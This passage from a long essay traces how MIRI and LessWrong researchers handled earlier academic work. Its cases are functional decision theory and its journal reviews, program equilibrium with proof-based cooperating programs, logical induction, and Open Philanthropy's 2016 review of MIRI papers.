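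Under the institute's division of labour, Yudkowsky could go on thinking as before while other people found the precedents. This eventually worked with Sobel's article, when Muehlhauser and Williamson's summary led Yudkowsky to revise his view. But the arrangement depended on a few people, and Muehlhauser admitted that the research team "took a hit" when he became executive director.

His remark that papers forced him to connect his claims to other research still deserves some weight. Even someone who likes libraries may skip a literature search when writing a quick post, and the prospect of publication gave him a reason to do one. Writing papers probably strengthened a habit he already had. Yudkowsky's paper suggests that the format did much less for an author without that habit.

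### Mathematics, then private research

One commenter had argued in 2012 that only mathematical results would bring real progress towards a provably friendly AI. MIRI moved in that direction from 2013. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it cut back public outreach and concentrated on technical research, and by 2014 it was publishing papers on decision theory and on reasoning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows). The nearest precedents for this work were more often in logic, game theory and computer science than in ethics, so the reading Muehlhauser had done was less useful.

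In December 2011, Muehlhauser expressed a fear of misuse, comparing instructions for building dangerous AI with instructions for making a lethal airborne virus. Six months later, though, he argued that secret work by Yudkowsky and a colleague did little to convince outsiders that the institute could do research. In 2018, under his successor, Nate Soares, MIRI began keeping most new research private out of a stronger fear of misuse, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default".

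Referees and forum commenters can't check research that is kept secret. If a MIRI researcher rediscovered an old theorem in 2019 and the result stayed private, only colleagues could point out the earlier proof. MIRI continued to publish some work, including a series of posts on agents that are part of the world they reason about. But after 2018 MIRI chose what to publish partly on grounds of safety, so the references in its public documents are a poor guide to how its researchers used earlier work in general.

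## Timeless and functional decision theory: from posts to the Journal of Philosophy

Yudkowsky outlined his main idea about decision theory in a forum post in August 2009, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a version of it in May 2020. In between, a philosophy journal rejected another paper on the idea, and the referee posted his objections on his blog. His account and the surviving drafts show in fair detail what he wanted and what the authors changed.

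### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists study how a rational person should choose, given what she believes and wants. Their two main theories give opposite answers to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only B. Before you choose, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time puts the million in B if and only if she expects you to take only B, and then she leaves.

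Evidential decision theorists choose the action they would most like to learn they had taken. If you learned that you had taken only B, you could be 99 per cent sure of the million, so that choice is worth $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth $11,000 on average, from a 1 per cent chance of the million plus the $1,000 in A.

Causal decision theorists count only what an action brings about, and nothing you do now can change what is in B. If p is the chance that B is full, taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more than taking B alone, whatever p is. Causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000.

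Evidential decision theory looks worse in another standard case, where smoking is harmless but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. On the usual reading, an evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though refusing would not remove it.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommended both taking one box and smoking. He treated the cases differently because the predictor has a model of how you decide, and the lesion does not. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 must both show 7,336, even on opposite sides of the world. In the same way, an accurate model of you will reach whatever conclusion you reach. He proposed choosing as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model. So when you imagine taking only box B, you should imagine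 it full. The lesion doesn't run your procedure, so you may as well smoke.

In all three theories, you multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results. The theories differ in which probability you use. For an action a and a state of the world s, evidential theorists use P(s | a), the chance of s given that you do a. Causal theorists use P(s | do(a)), where "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means changing your action directly while leaving its causes as they were. Yudkowsky's approach uses P(s | do(my procedure outputs a)). The imagined change is then one step earlier, in the procedure that determines both your action and the prediction.

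### Two posts in August 2009

Readers were already referring to Yudkowsky's unpublished "timeless decision theory", and one asked how anyone could make sense of the references. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, published before Yudkowsky did. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August.

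Dai asks readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, in a world that is a program containing that algorithm. The algorithm should choose the output that makes the whole program turn out best. One of his examples is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, had posted in March. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she asks you for $100. On tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on heads.

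Suppose you start with $100. An algorithm that pays when the coin lands heads ends up with nothing half the time and $10,100 the other half, for an average of $5,050. One that refuses always ends up with $100. Dai's algorithm pays, even though paying seems pointless once the coin has landed heads, because it still counts the tails outcome. Ordinary reasoners update on what they see and drop that outcome, so Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory.

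Yudkowsky responded six days later with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Dai had asked why he hadn't said earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky explained that a proper account "really takes a mini-book" and that he doubted writing one would be the best use of his time. Instead, he listed starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could rebuild the theory. He also gave a long list of what he was leaving out, including worked examples and most of the argument.

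The post names scholarly sources, unlike Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on extrapolated volition. It recommends Pearl's *Causality*, Marion Ledwig's thesis on Newcomb's problem and an anthology called *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, and it criticises James Joyce's book on causal decision theory. Yudkowsky had clearly read about the dispute between the two main theories, but he was much less generous to the philosophers who had tried to get beyond it. He planned to end his book by chiding philosophers who had "blithely decided" that the rational course of action systematically loses, and that rational people must betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

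Some well-known philosophers had argued the opposite, and the anthology he recommended has chapters by two of them, David Gauthier on the rationality of cooperation and Edward McClennen on resolute choice in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with people who share that disposition, and to act on it when the time comes. McClennen called a similar idea "resolute choice", which means adopting the best plan and carrying it out, even if another action would look better to someone starting afresh later. The computer scientist Gary Drescher came even closer to Yudkowsky's view in *Good and Real* (2006), where he argued that an action can be a means to something it does not cause, such as the million in box B.

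Neither Dai nor Yudkowsky named any of the three in these posts. Two other precedents appeared too late for the posts to cite. Christopher Meacham's article on binding oneself, probably the nearest precedent for Dai's proposal, is dated 2010, though copies may have circulated earlier. In it, agents do what they would earlier have wanted to commit themselves to doing. Wolfgang Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should take one box came out in 2012.

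The posts would still have added something to the earlier books by Gauthier and McClennen, which dealt mainly with people's plans and dispositions and did not explain how a choice could be linked to a copy of the same calculation elsewhere. The books would have been most useful for the objections they had already attracted. Critics had asked why, if being the sort of person who keeps an agreement benefits you, it must also be rational to keep it once the other side has delivered. The main objection philosophers later raised against Yudkowsky's theory is close to this one.

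LessWrong's readers were better at testing the argument than at identifying earlier work like it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a prisoner's dilemma in which you submit a program to play against programs that follow timeless decision theory. A program that follows causal decision theory scores 6, because it defects while the others cooperate. One that follows the timeless theory scores 5. Yudkowsky conceded that the case fell outside the class of problems his theory was meant for. In February 2010 Drescher posted *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) on the forum. Six months after first outlining the theory, Yudkowsky was getting criticism from the person whose published work was probably closest to it, and who would have been a good referee for a journal.

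### From the 2010 report to the papers of 2017

In 2010 the Singularity Institute issued a longer but unfinished account, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, which presented the idea as an extension of Pearl's causal diagrams. Yudkowsky argued that the theory leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The institute's researchers were following philosophy journals by 2015, since *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) lists Meacham's and Spohn's articles among its references.

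Two papers followed in 2017, with the theory renamed functional decision theory. In March, MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares had written with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist. The two presented it at a philosophy workshop in May. Yudkowsky and Soares's much longer preprint came out in October. Levinstein was therefore involved before the preprint appeared, and his paper with Soares is not a revision of it.

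| Precedent | Posts of August 2009 | Yudkowsky and Soares | *Cheating Death in Damascus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | No, though Yudkowsky recommends an anthology with his chapter | Yes, a 1994 article | Yes, the same article |
| McClennen | No, though the same anthology has his chapter | No | No |
| Drescher | No | Yes | No |
| Meacham | Probably too late | Yes | Yes |
| Spohn | Too late | Yes | Yes |

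McClennen is listed in the references of both 2017 papers, but only as an editor of the volume in which the Death in Damascus case first appeared.

The preprint lists 47 references but mentions the precedents together in one sentence, which describes their ideas as "reminiscent of" the new theory, just after calling that theory "entirely new". Gauthier's article deserved more discussion. In it he argued that you should keep a promise if you will still be better off than if you had never made it. But he no longer thought you should carry out a threat that had failed to deter someone, because by then you would do better to drop it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask people to stick to a policy even after it has failed, so Gauthier seems to have rejected one of the most disputed parts of their view 23 years earlier.

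Yudkowsky and Soares's clearest example is a blackmailer who will release a secret, at a cost to you of $1,000,000, unless you pay $1,000. She sends her letter only if she predicts that you will pay, so people who refuse almost never receive one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that you should refuse even after receiving the letter. Suppose that 0.09 per cent of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is the better policy. Above an error rate of 0.1 per cent, paying is better. The preprint misplaces a decimal point here and gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which you should pay, although refusing would then cost only $110 on average.

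### Schwarz's report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) says that he recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. He published parts of his report because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance inside it.

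Schwarz disagreed with the theory but did not count that against publication, since published papers rarely convince him. He thought the paper made a significant point but fell short on clarity, the quality of its arguments and its treatment of the literature.

Only the fifth of Schwarz's six complaints is wholly about missing precedents. In it, he wrote that functional decision theory closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the proposal in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and that the paper mentioned neither. The sixth is partly about literature too. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to show that both standard theories fail, but according to Schwarz they ignored most of the detailed versions of causal decision theory and passed over evidential decision theorists' replies to the smoking case.

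The other four complaints do not depend on whom the paper cited. The most serious concerns what it means to suppose that your decision procedure gives a different output. A procedure is a mathematical function, so if it in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 have a different sum. Mathematicians do suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime number, but they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the procedure recommended two boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, so the theory would give no useful advice. Schwarz also argued that such suppositions break the ordinary rules of probability, which the paper relied on when it used a theorem of Joyce's.

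Another complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares constantly describe their theory as outperforming its rivals without settling how to measure performance. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better over a whole life because they receive fewer letters. Schwarz invented a case in which followers of functional decision theory do worse even over a lifetime. You know that having a child would make you miserable, but you think your father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory ruled out having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist, so under the theory you should have the child.

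Schwarz's readers defended the theory in the comments. One argued that the cases where its followers lose are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and otherwise rarer than the cases where they win. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors all along, and that a better test of a theory was how well it handles each decision, however the person came to face it. Another reader quoted a LessWrong reply arguing that the person holding the letter can't assume she is real. She might be the blackmailer's simulation, in which case her refusal stops the real letter from being sent. Schwarz was not persuaded, because he was sure that he was not a simulation.

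Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the worry about impossible suppositions in their preprint. They pointed out that a causal decision theorist whose behaviour follows fixed laws can take only one action, yet she too imagines taking others. Schwarz disputed the comparison because when he imagines taking one box, he imagines a world in which his decision procedure also chose one box, and nothing in that world is mathematically impossible. He seems to have the stronger argument on this point, since Yudkowsky and Soares themselves listed the lack of a method for such suppositions as the main open problem for their theory.

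Schwarz thought the journal rejected the paper mainly because it was not clear and accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions. A thorough literature search would have dealt with one of his six complaints and part of another.

### MacAskill's critique

A year later the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill posted his own objections on LessWrong, at the suggestion of Carl Shulman, who had earlier written papers for the Singularity Institute. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) apologised for a text that was sloppier than a philosophy paper should be and "lacking in appropriate references". He knowingly left out references when writing for a forum, which directly supports the view that format affects citation. It also fits the visibility explanation, since he was in effect publishing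 a draft.

MacAskill's best-known example is a choice between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb on the left only if she expected you to choose right, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she expected you to choose right. You can see the bomb, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again. Functional decision theorists take the left box, because people whose decision procedure chooses left almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the better option when you know exactly what each one will lead to.

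He also questioned whether the theory delivers the one-box answer it was designed for. A predictor might make her prediction using only the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Her method then doesn't depend on your decision procedure, so on the most natural reading the theory recommends taking both boxes. Even if she runs a simulation, MacAskill doubted that there is a fact about whether it runs the same procedure as you. He imagined a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every result that we would write without one. It is computing something different from our calculators if the sign means "negative" there, but doing the same sum if the sign means "positive".

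The closest MacAskill came to accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of missing their precedents was a complaint about vocabulary. Moral philosophers commonly distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, the method a person should use to decide. Utilitarians, for example, may judge acts by total happiness and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating. MacAskill thought that many claims about functional decision theorists getting more utility were about the best procedure, whereas causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging acts. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that it is good to be the kind of person who refuses blackmail while insisting that paying is the rational act. Reading earlier work can help here, because using the distinction would have forced Yudkowsky and Soares to say whether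 they were proposing a criterion or a procedure.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied in the comments that the vagueness was partly deliberate. He described functional decision theory as an umbrella term for several related theories and said Dai's updateless version gave a clear standard, by which the best policy is the one with the highest expected value before you have seen anything. In the bomb case, choosing left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, while choosing right costs $100 every time. Choosing left is better on average unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Demski added that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how people come to be in it.

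That answer makes the theory more precise, but it won't persuade anyone who agrees with MacAskill, because he denies that the average matters once you can see the bomb. The argument had moved little by mid-2026. In June the forum post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeated the philosophers' complaint that LessWrong's writers often make mistakes about decision theory. Nine days later *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) described an impasse between two sides that refuse to give up their intuitions. It suggested that the forum's theory has a different aim from the academic ones and is better understood as a theory of commitment, which brings the discussion back towards Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham.

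### What changed before publication

MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and the paper appeared the following May (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Readers can follow most of the revisions through the 2017 workshop paper and an anonymised manuscript prepared for the journal.

The references barely changed. The workshop version (Soares and Levinstein 2017) lists 20 works and the manuscript names 21, not counting posts and reports from MIRI's own circle, which the manuscript conceals to keep the authors anonymous. The authors added a book by Brian Skyrms, to whom they now credited the smoking case, and replaced one article by Ellery Eells with another. By comparison, authors in Stephen's study of peer review added about eight references per paper. The manuscript still doesn't mention Fisher, McClennen or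 *Morals by Agreement*, and it names Gauthier's 1994 article only once, in a list of related ideas. It was therefore open to the same complaint about missing precedents that Schwarz had made about the rejected paper, which had more than twice as many references, at least as a preprint.

The authors revised their claims more than their references. In the workshop paper, they write that a predictor in Newcomb's problem must run an algorithm very similar to yours. In the journal manuscript, they assume only that her prediction depends on your algorithm in some way, and allow that she might look you up in a reliable appointment book. They also add a variant of MacAskill's example of the Scots and the English, in which 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. They accept that a blue-eyed functional decision theorist should then take both boxes.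 MacAskill had read a revised version of the paper before he posted his critique, so it is unclear whether he prompted the new passage or the authors had already written it.

They also separated the agent's own algorithm from functional decision theory as a general rule. Schwarz had objected that Yudkowsky and Soares asked people to imagine the theory giving different advice to everyone who had ever followed it, including their fathers. Soares co-wrote both papers and would have known of that objection, though a referee at the second journal could have raised it independently. In their conclusion, the authors concede that the theory "will remain underspecified in important respects" until someone explains how to reason about mathematical impossibilities. The published abstract no longer calls the counterexamples to the older theories "fatal", and it omits the earlier caveat that a full account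 would need a theory of such impossibilities.

The theory stayed the same. The manuscript has the same main formula as the workshop paper, and the authors still use MIRI's term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between two runs of one procedure. But they explain the theory through David Lewis's "dependency hypotheses", statements about how the world would turn out under each available action, so readers who know Lewis can see which part of his account they have changed. The workshop paper already used this explanation, so the authors adopted it before the journal's review.

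Levinstein's paper and the preprint differ most in their cases. In the preprint, Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing blackmail after the letter has arrived, and taking one box when you can see money in both. *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes neither case. In its strongest example, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow and has already predicted where you will be. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo or pay to climb Mount Olympus. If Death finds you in either city, you get nothing. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $500 to you after the cost of the climb. Escaping him is worth $1,000 in a city, but leaves you $1 worse off on Olympus.

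| Where you go | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death has decided to go, at least one of the cities is better for you than Olympus. Causal decision theorists therefore go to one of the cities and die with nothing. Functional decision theorists expect Death to be wherever they go, so they climb Olympus and get $500. This case is much easier to accept than the bomb, because nobody has to knowingly choose a worse outcome. Evidential decision theorists climb too, so MIRI's announcement was wrong to say that the new theory does better than all earlier ones "in every case". The paper needs a separate example against evidential decision theory, about a letter that is bad news but changes nothing. It also concedes that Newcomb's problem can't settle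 the matter, because intuitions about it are too divided.

Soares co-wrote both papers, the preprint with Yudkowsky and the journal article with Levinstein, so Levinstein probably had a good deal to do with this choice of cases. The papers also had different purposes, and the preprint, as a long exposition of the theory, had more reason to include its strangest results. The cases were chosen before the journal's referees saw the paper.

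Soares and Fallenstein had also listed the precedents by Meacham and Spohn in 2015, before Levinstein's paper and without review by a philosophy journal, and the workshop version cited Gauthier. This is evidence against the idea that referees closed the gap. But MIRI's researchers were by then writing with academic readers in mind, and the prospect of review may have led them to look for earlier work.

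## Program equilibrium and logical induction: the mathematical reports

Some of the work that grew out of LessWrong's decision theory was mathematical, and there too researchers missed earlier publications. Mathematicians can usually settle whether one work anticipates another faster than philosophers can, because they can check whether two proofs establish the same result.

### Programs that read each other's code

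In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who meet only once will probably both defect and get 1 each.

Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. You could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If your opponent submits the same program, you both get 2. If she submits anything else, your program defects and she gets at most 1, so she has no reason to switch. The game theorist Tennenholtz named this kind of stable pair in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

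The arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by the MIRI researcher Andrew Critch, gives the example of adding a comment to one copy of the program. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the two copies no longer match, so they defect against each other. Having your program run the opponent's to see what it does is no better, because the two programs may keep running each other forever without making a move.

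In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host recalls a tournament in which many entrants still used simple matching, looking for a string of characters that meant "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that the trick quite makes sense, but thinks it can be better than nothing for a program with little time to analyse its opponent.

### Cooperation by proof

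Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) presented a sturdier method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program FairBot uses the standard axioms of arithmetic to search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

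The outcome between two FairBots is harder to predict. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, determines which occurs. Suppose you can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof. By the theorem, you can then prove the statement itself.

If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement proved would be true. Anyone can prove this implication by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, a proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

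FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so misses the 3 points it could get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

A real program can't search through proofs forever. Barasz and colleagues wrote that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length were well known to logicians, and left the details to interested readers. Critch worked out such a version, which appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Oesterheld took a different approach in "Robust Program Equilibrium", published the same year in *Theory and Decision*. His program usually simulates its opponent and copies the result, but occasionally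 cooperates without running the simulation, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. FairBot has since appeared in work from outside MIRI's circle, including *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which repeats the argument from Löb's theorem in an appendix.

### How the authors found the precedents

Most of these ideas first appeared in posts by Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor. In 2009 he described a tournament between programs that could read each other's code, and proposed one that cooperates with any program that begins with the same block of code. A reader soon objected that an extra comment inside the block would break the match. In the same post, Slepnev suggested using random numbers to keep programs from simulating each other endlessly, ten years before Oesterheld's article. In 2010 he posted a puzzle about programs that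 search for proofs of cooperation. He warned that his solution might be wrong, since he had studied the subject for only four days.

Neither post named an academic precedent, although the economist Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 had all described a program that cooperates only with its exact copy. The 2010 puzzle also had a precedent in philosophy. Slepnev wanted to formalise Yudkowsky's strategy of cooperating if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Peter Danielson, who had coined "artificial morality", favoured nearly the same strategy under the name "reciprocal cooperation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes Danielson's strategy and was free online before Slepnev's first post, so a paywall can't explain the omission.

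In 2012 Slepnev reported that he had found Tennenholtz's work by accident about a month earlier. His post, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, also lists articles by Lance Fortnow and by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes. He wrote that the discovery gave him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

Slepnev had already looked for earlier work, but with the wrong keywords. On LessWrong the idea was called "quining cooperation", after the programmers' word for a program that prints its own code. Patrick LaVictoire, a postdoctoral mathematician, had also searched at Slepnev's request and found nothing. Slepnev eventually came across Fortnow's article while looking for work on decisions with limited computing time. One reader advised others in this position to read papers for their background sections rather than their results, because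 those sections give the names to search for.

Slepnev was also writing an academic paper that year. In the sections he posted on the forum, apparently before his discovery, he proved that exact copies can cooperate and credited nobody. This is a rare example of a draft meant for publication but not yet shown to a referee. He named precedents no better in it than in his posts, which supports the visibility explanation. Readers did find gaps in the draft's assumptions about the length of proofs.

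LaVictoire's failed search does not fit the common-cause explanation well. He had the academic training that Slepnev lacked, but it was in mathematics, and the earlier work was in game theory, where it went by a different name. A referee who knew game theory would probably have recognised the idea immediately.

LaVictoire and Yudkowsky wrote the 2014 paper with four others. It acknowledged that Howard and McAfee, as well as Tennenholtz, had described a program equivalent to its CliqueBot. The introduction alone cites 19 works, including an unpublished draft in which Slepnev had proved that two FairBots cooperate. As far as the record shows, the six co-authors supplied all three names themselves, rather than getting them from a commenter. The references were already in the January 2014 preprint, before a version appeared at a workshop that year, so the workshop's referees were probably not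 responsible for them.

The introduction also argues against a rival method, which sometimes gives several solutions or none. It covers the philosophy in less depth. The Stanford entry refers readers to game theorist Ken Binmore's extended rebuttal of the argument that similar players should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues quote Binmore on another point and mention his rejection of cooperation only in a one-line footnote.

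Academics also had trouble tracing this history. In a refereed article, *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credited Howard with introducing the concept, though McAfee had described such a program four years before Howard. They may have missed McAfee's paper because it was apparently a working paper that never reached a journal. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists both men, along with Barasz and colleagues.

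### *Logical Induction*

The problem of logical uncertainty is how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that are already fixed, such as whether some remote digit of pi is a 7. Most people would say the chance is one in ten, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the definition of pi determines the digit. In September 2016 MIRI issued *Logical Induction*, a report of well over a hundred pages by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, which proposed a standard for handling this uncertainty well.

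*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version, uses a stock market to explain the standard in its abstract. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader could make unlimited money by selling those shares, since only about a tenth of them would pay out. A reasoner meets the standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can do this. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the standard, and that such an algorithm will learn to predict many mathematical facts before anyone proves them. The algorithm is far too slow for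 practical use.

*Logical Induction* traces its subject back to George Boole in the nineteenth century and takes its notion of coherent probabilities from Haim Gaifman's 1964 work. It also identifies Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, also from 1964, as the older method to compare it with. The forum's early posts discussed earlier research much less. Logical uncertainty was central to the decision theory Yudkowsky outlined in 2009, but the works he recommended were about causation and Newcomb's problem.

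No referee had asked for these references, so the report counts against the view that self-publishing leads to neglect of earlier work. It is imperfect evidence, though, because its authors were used to writing for referees. MIRI's version histories show that Garrabrant and others issued an earlier report on logical uncertainty in October 2015 and edited it for a conference the following June. The shorter version of *Logical Induction* was also a conference paper, and its new title was closer to philosophers' name for the subject, the problem of logical omniscience.

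### Open Philanthropy's review

Also in 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and found its research hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff. Four of the foundation's technical advisers took part in the review, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside the foundation. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy officer who had earlier worked at FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The outside reviewers did not see logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

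Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives outside reviewers' answers to a form that asked whether each paper drew on "the most important and relevant prior work". MIRI had already released all three papers.

| Paper | Outside reviewers on earlier work | Outside reviewers on value |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on software that checks proofs about itself | It built on the most relevant work | An important milestone that about 20 people in the world could have begun at once |
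| *Inductive Coherence*, on probabilities that respect logical relations | One wanted a comparison with E. Mark Gold's work on learning languages; the other named uncited work on proof complexity | Neither was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning from results that arrive late | One listed missing works and a misdescribed one; the other thought the setting too new to have precedents | One found it only vaguely relevant to its stated purpose; the other thought a good graduate student could derive it in a day or two |

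The two reviewers of the paper on delays disagreed about whether it had any precedents. One listed nine works on learning from delayed feedback and said the paper should have used the existing framework instead of inventing its own notation. If a journal had sent the paper only to the other reviewer, it might have been published with no new references.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviews one by one in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). He admitted that the notation was stranger than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield", but said that the usual framework did not quite fit the problem. The first reviewer had also asked why the paper ignored a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters who have done well so far. Soares pointed out that the paper did address this method, in an example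 designed to show it failing.

Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down his predictions. He expected a few reviewers to dislike *Inductive Coherence* because of "a particular pet peeve", such as a failure to cite the right related work. He also said he would be surprised if anyone called the result about delays incorrect. One reviewer found gaps in its proofs but thought they could be fixed, and MIRI added clarifications to the preprint.

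Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was about what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 and listed MIRI's "limited engagement with mainstream academia" among its concerns. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable, but said that the two weaker papers had led directly to logical induction. Soares added that MIRI chose such problems partly because they were an awkward fit for academia. If he was right, MIRI was choosing topics for which it was unusually hard to tell which field had the closest earlier work.

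The paper praised for its use of earlier work had passed peer review at a conference in 2015, while the other two were preprints. Three papers are only weak evidence that publication format explains the difference, and the reviewer gave another reason for the praise, which was that one author had taken part in some of the earlier work. He was probably Ramana Kumar, a major contributor to HOL, the proof-checking software that the paper extended.

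## Pascal's mugging and the moral parliament: Oxford philosophers and Overcoming Bias

Bostrom, a trained philosopher, wrote for Overcoming Bias in the same years as Yudkowsky, who was self-taught. In October 2007 Yudkowsky posted a puzzle there that he called Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later wrote a journal article about it. In January 2009 Bostrom posted his own idea, the moral parliament, and mentioned that he was working on a paper about it. FHI issued a paper on the idea twelve years later.

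### Five dollars and a very large number

Pascal's Wager is the seventeenth-century argument that you should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky described a version with finite stakes, which don't cancel out so easily.

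A stranger says our world is a simulation and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you give him five dollars. The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion levels high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

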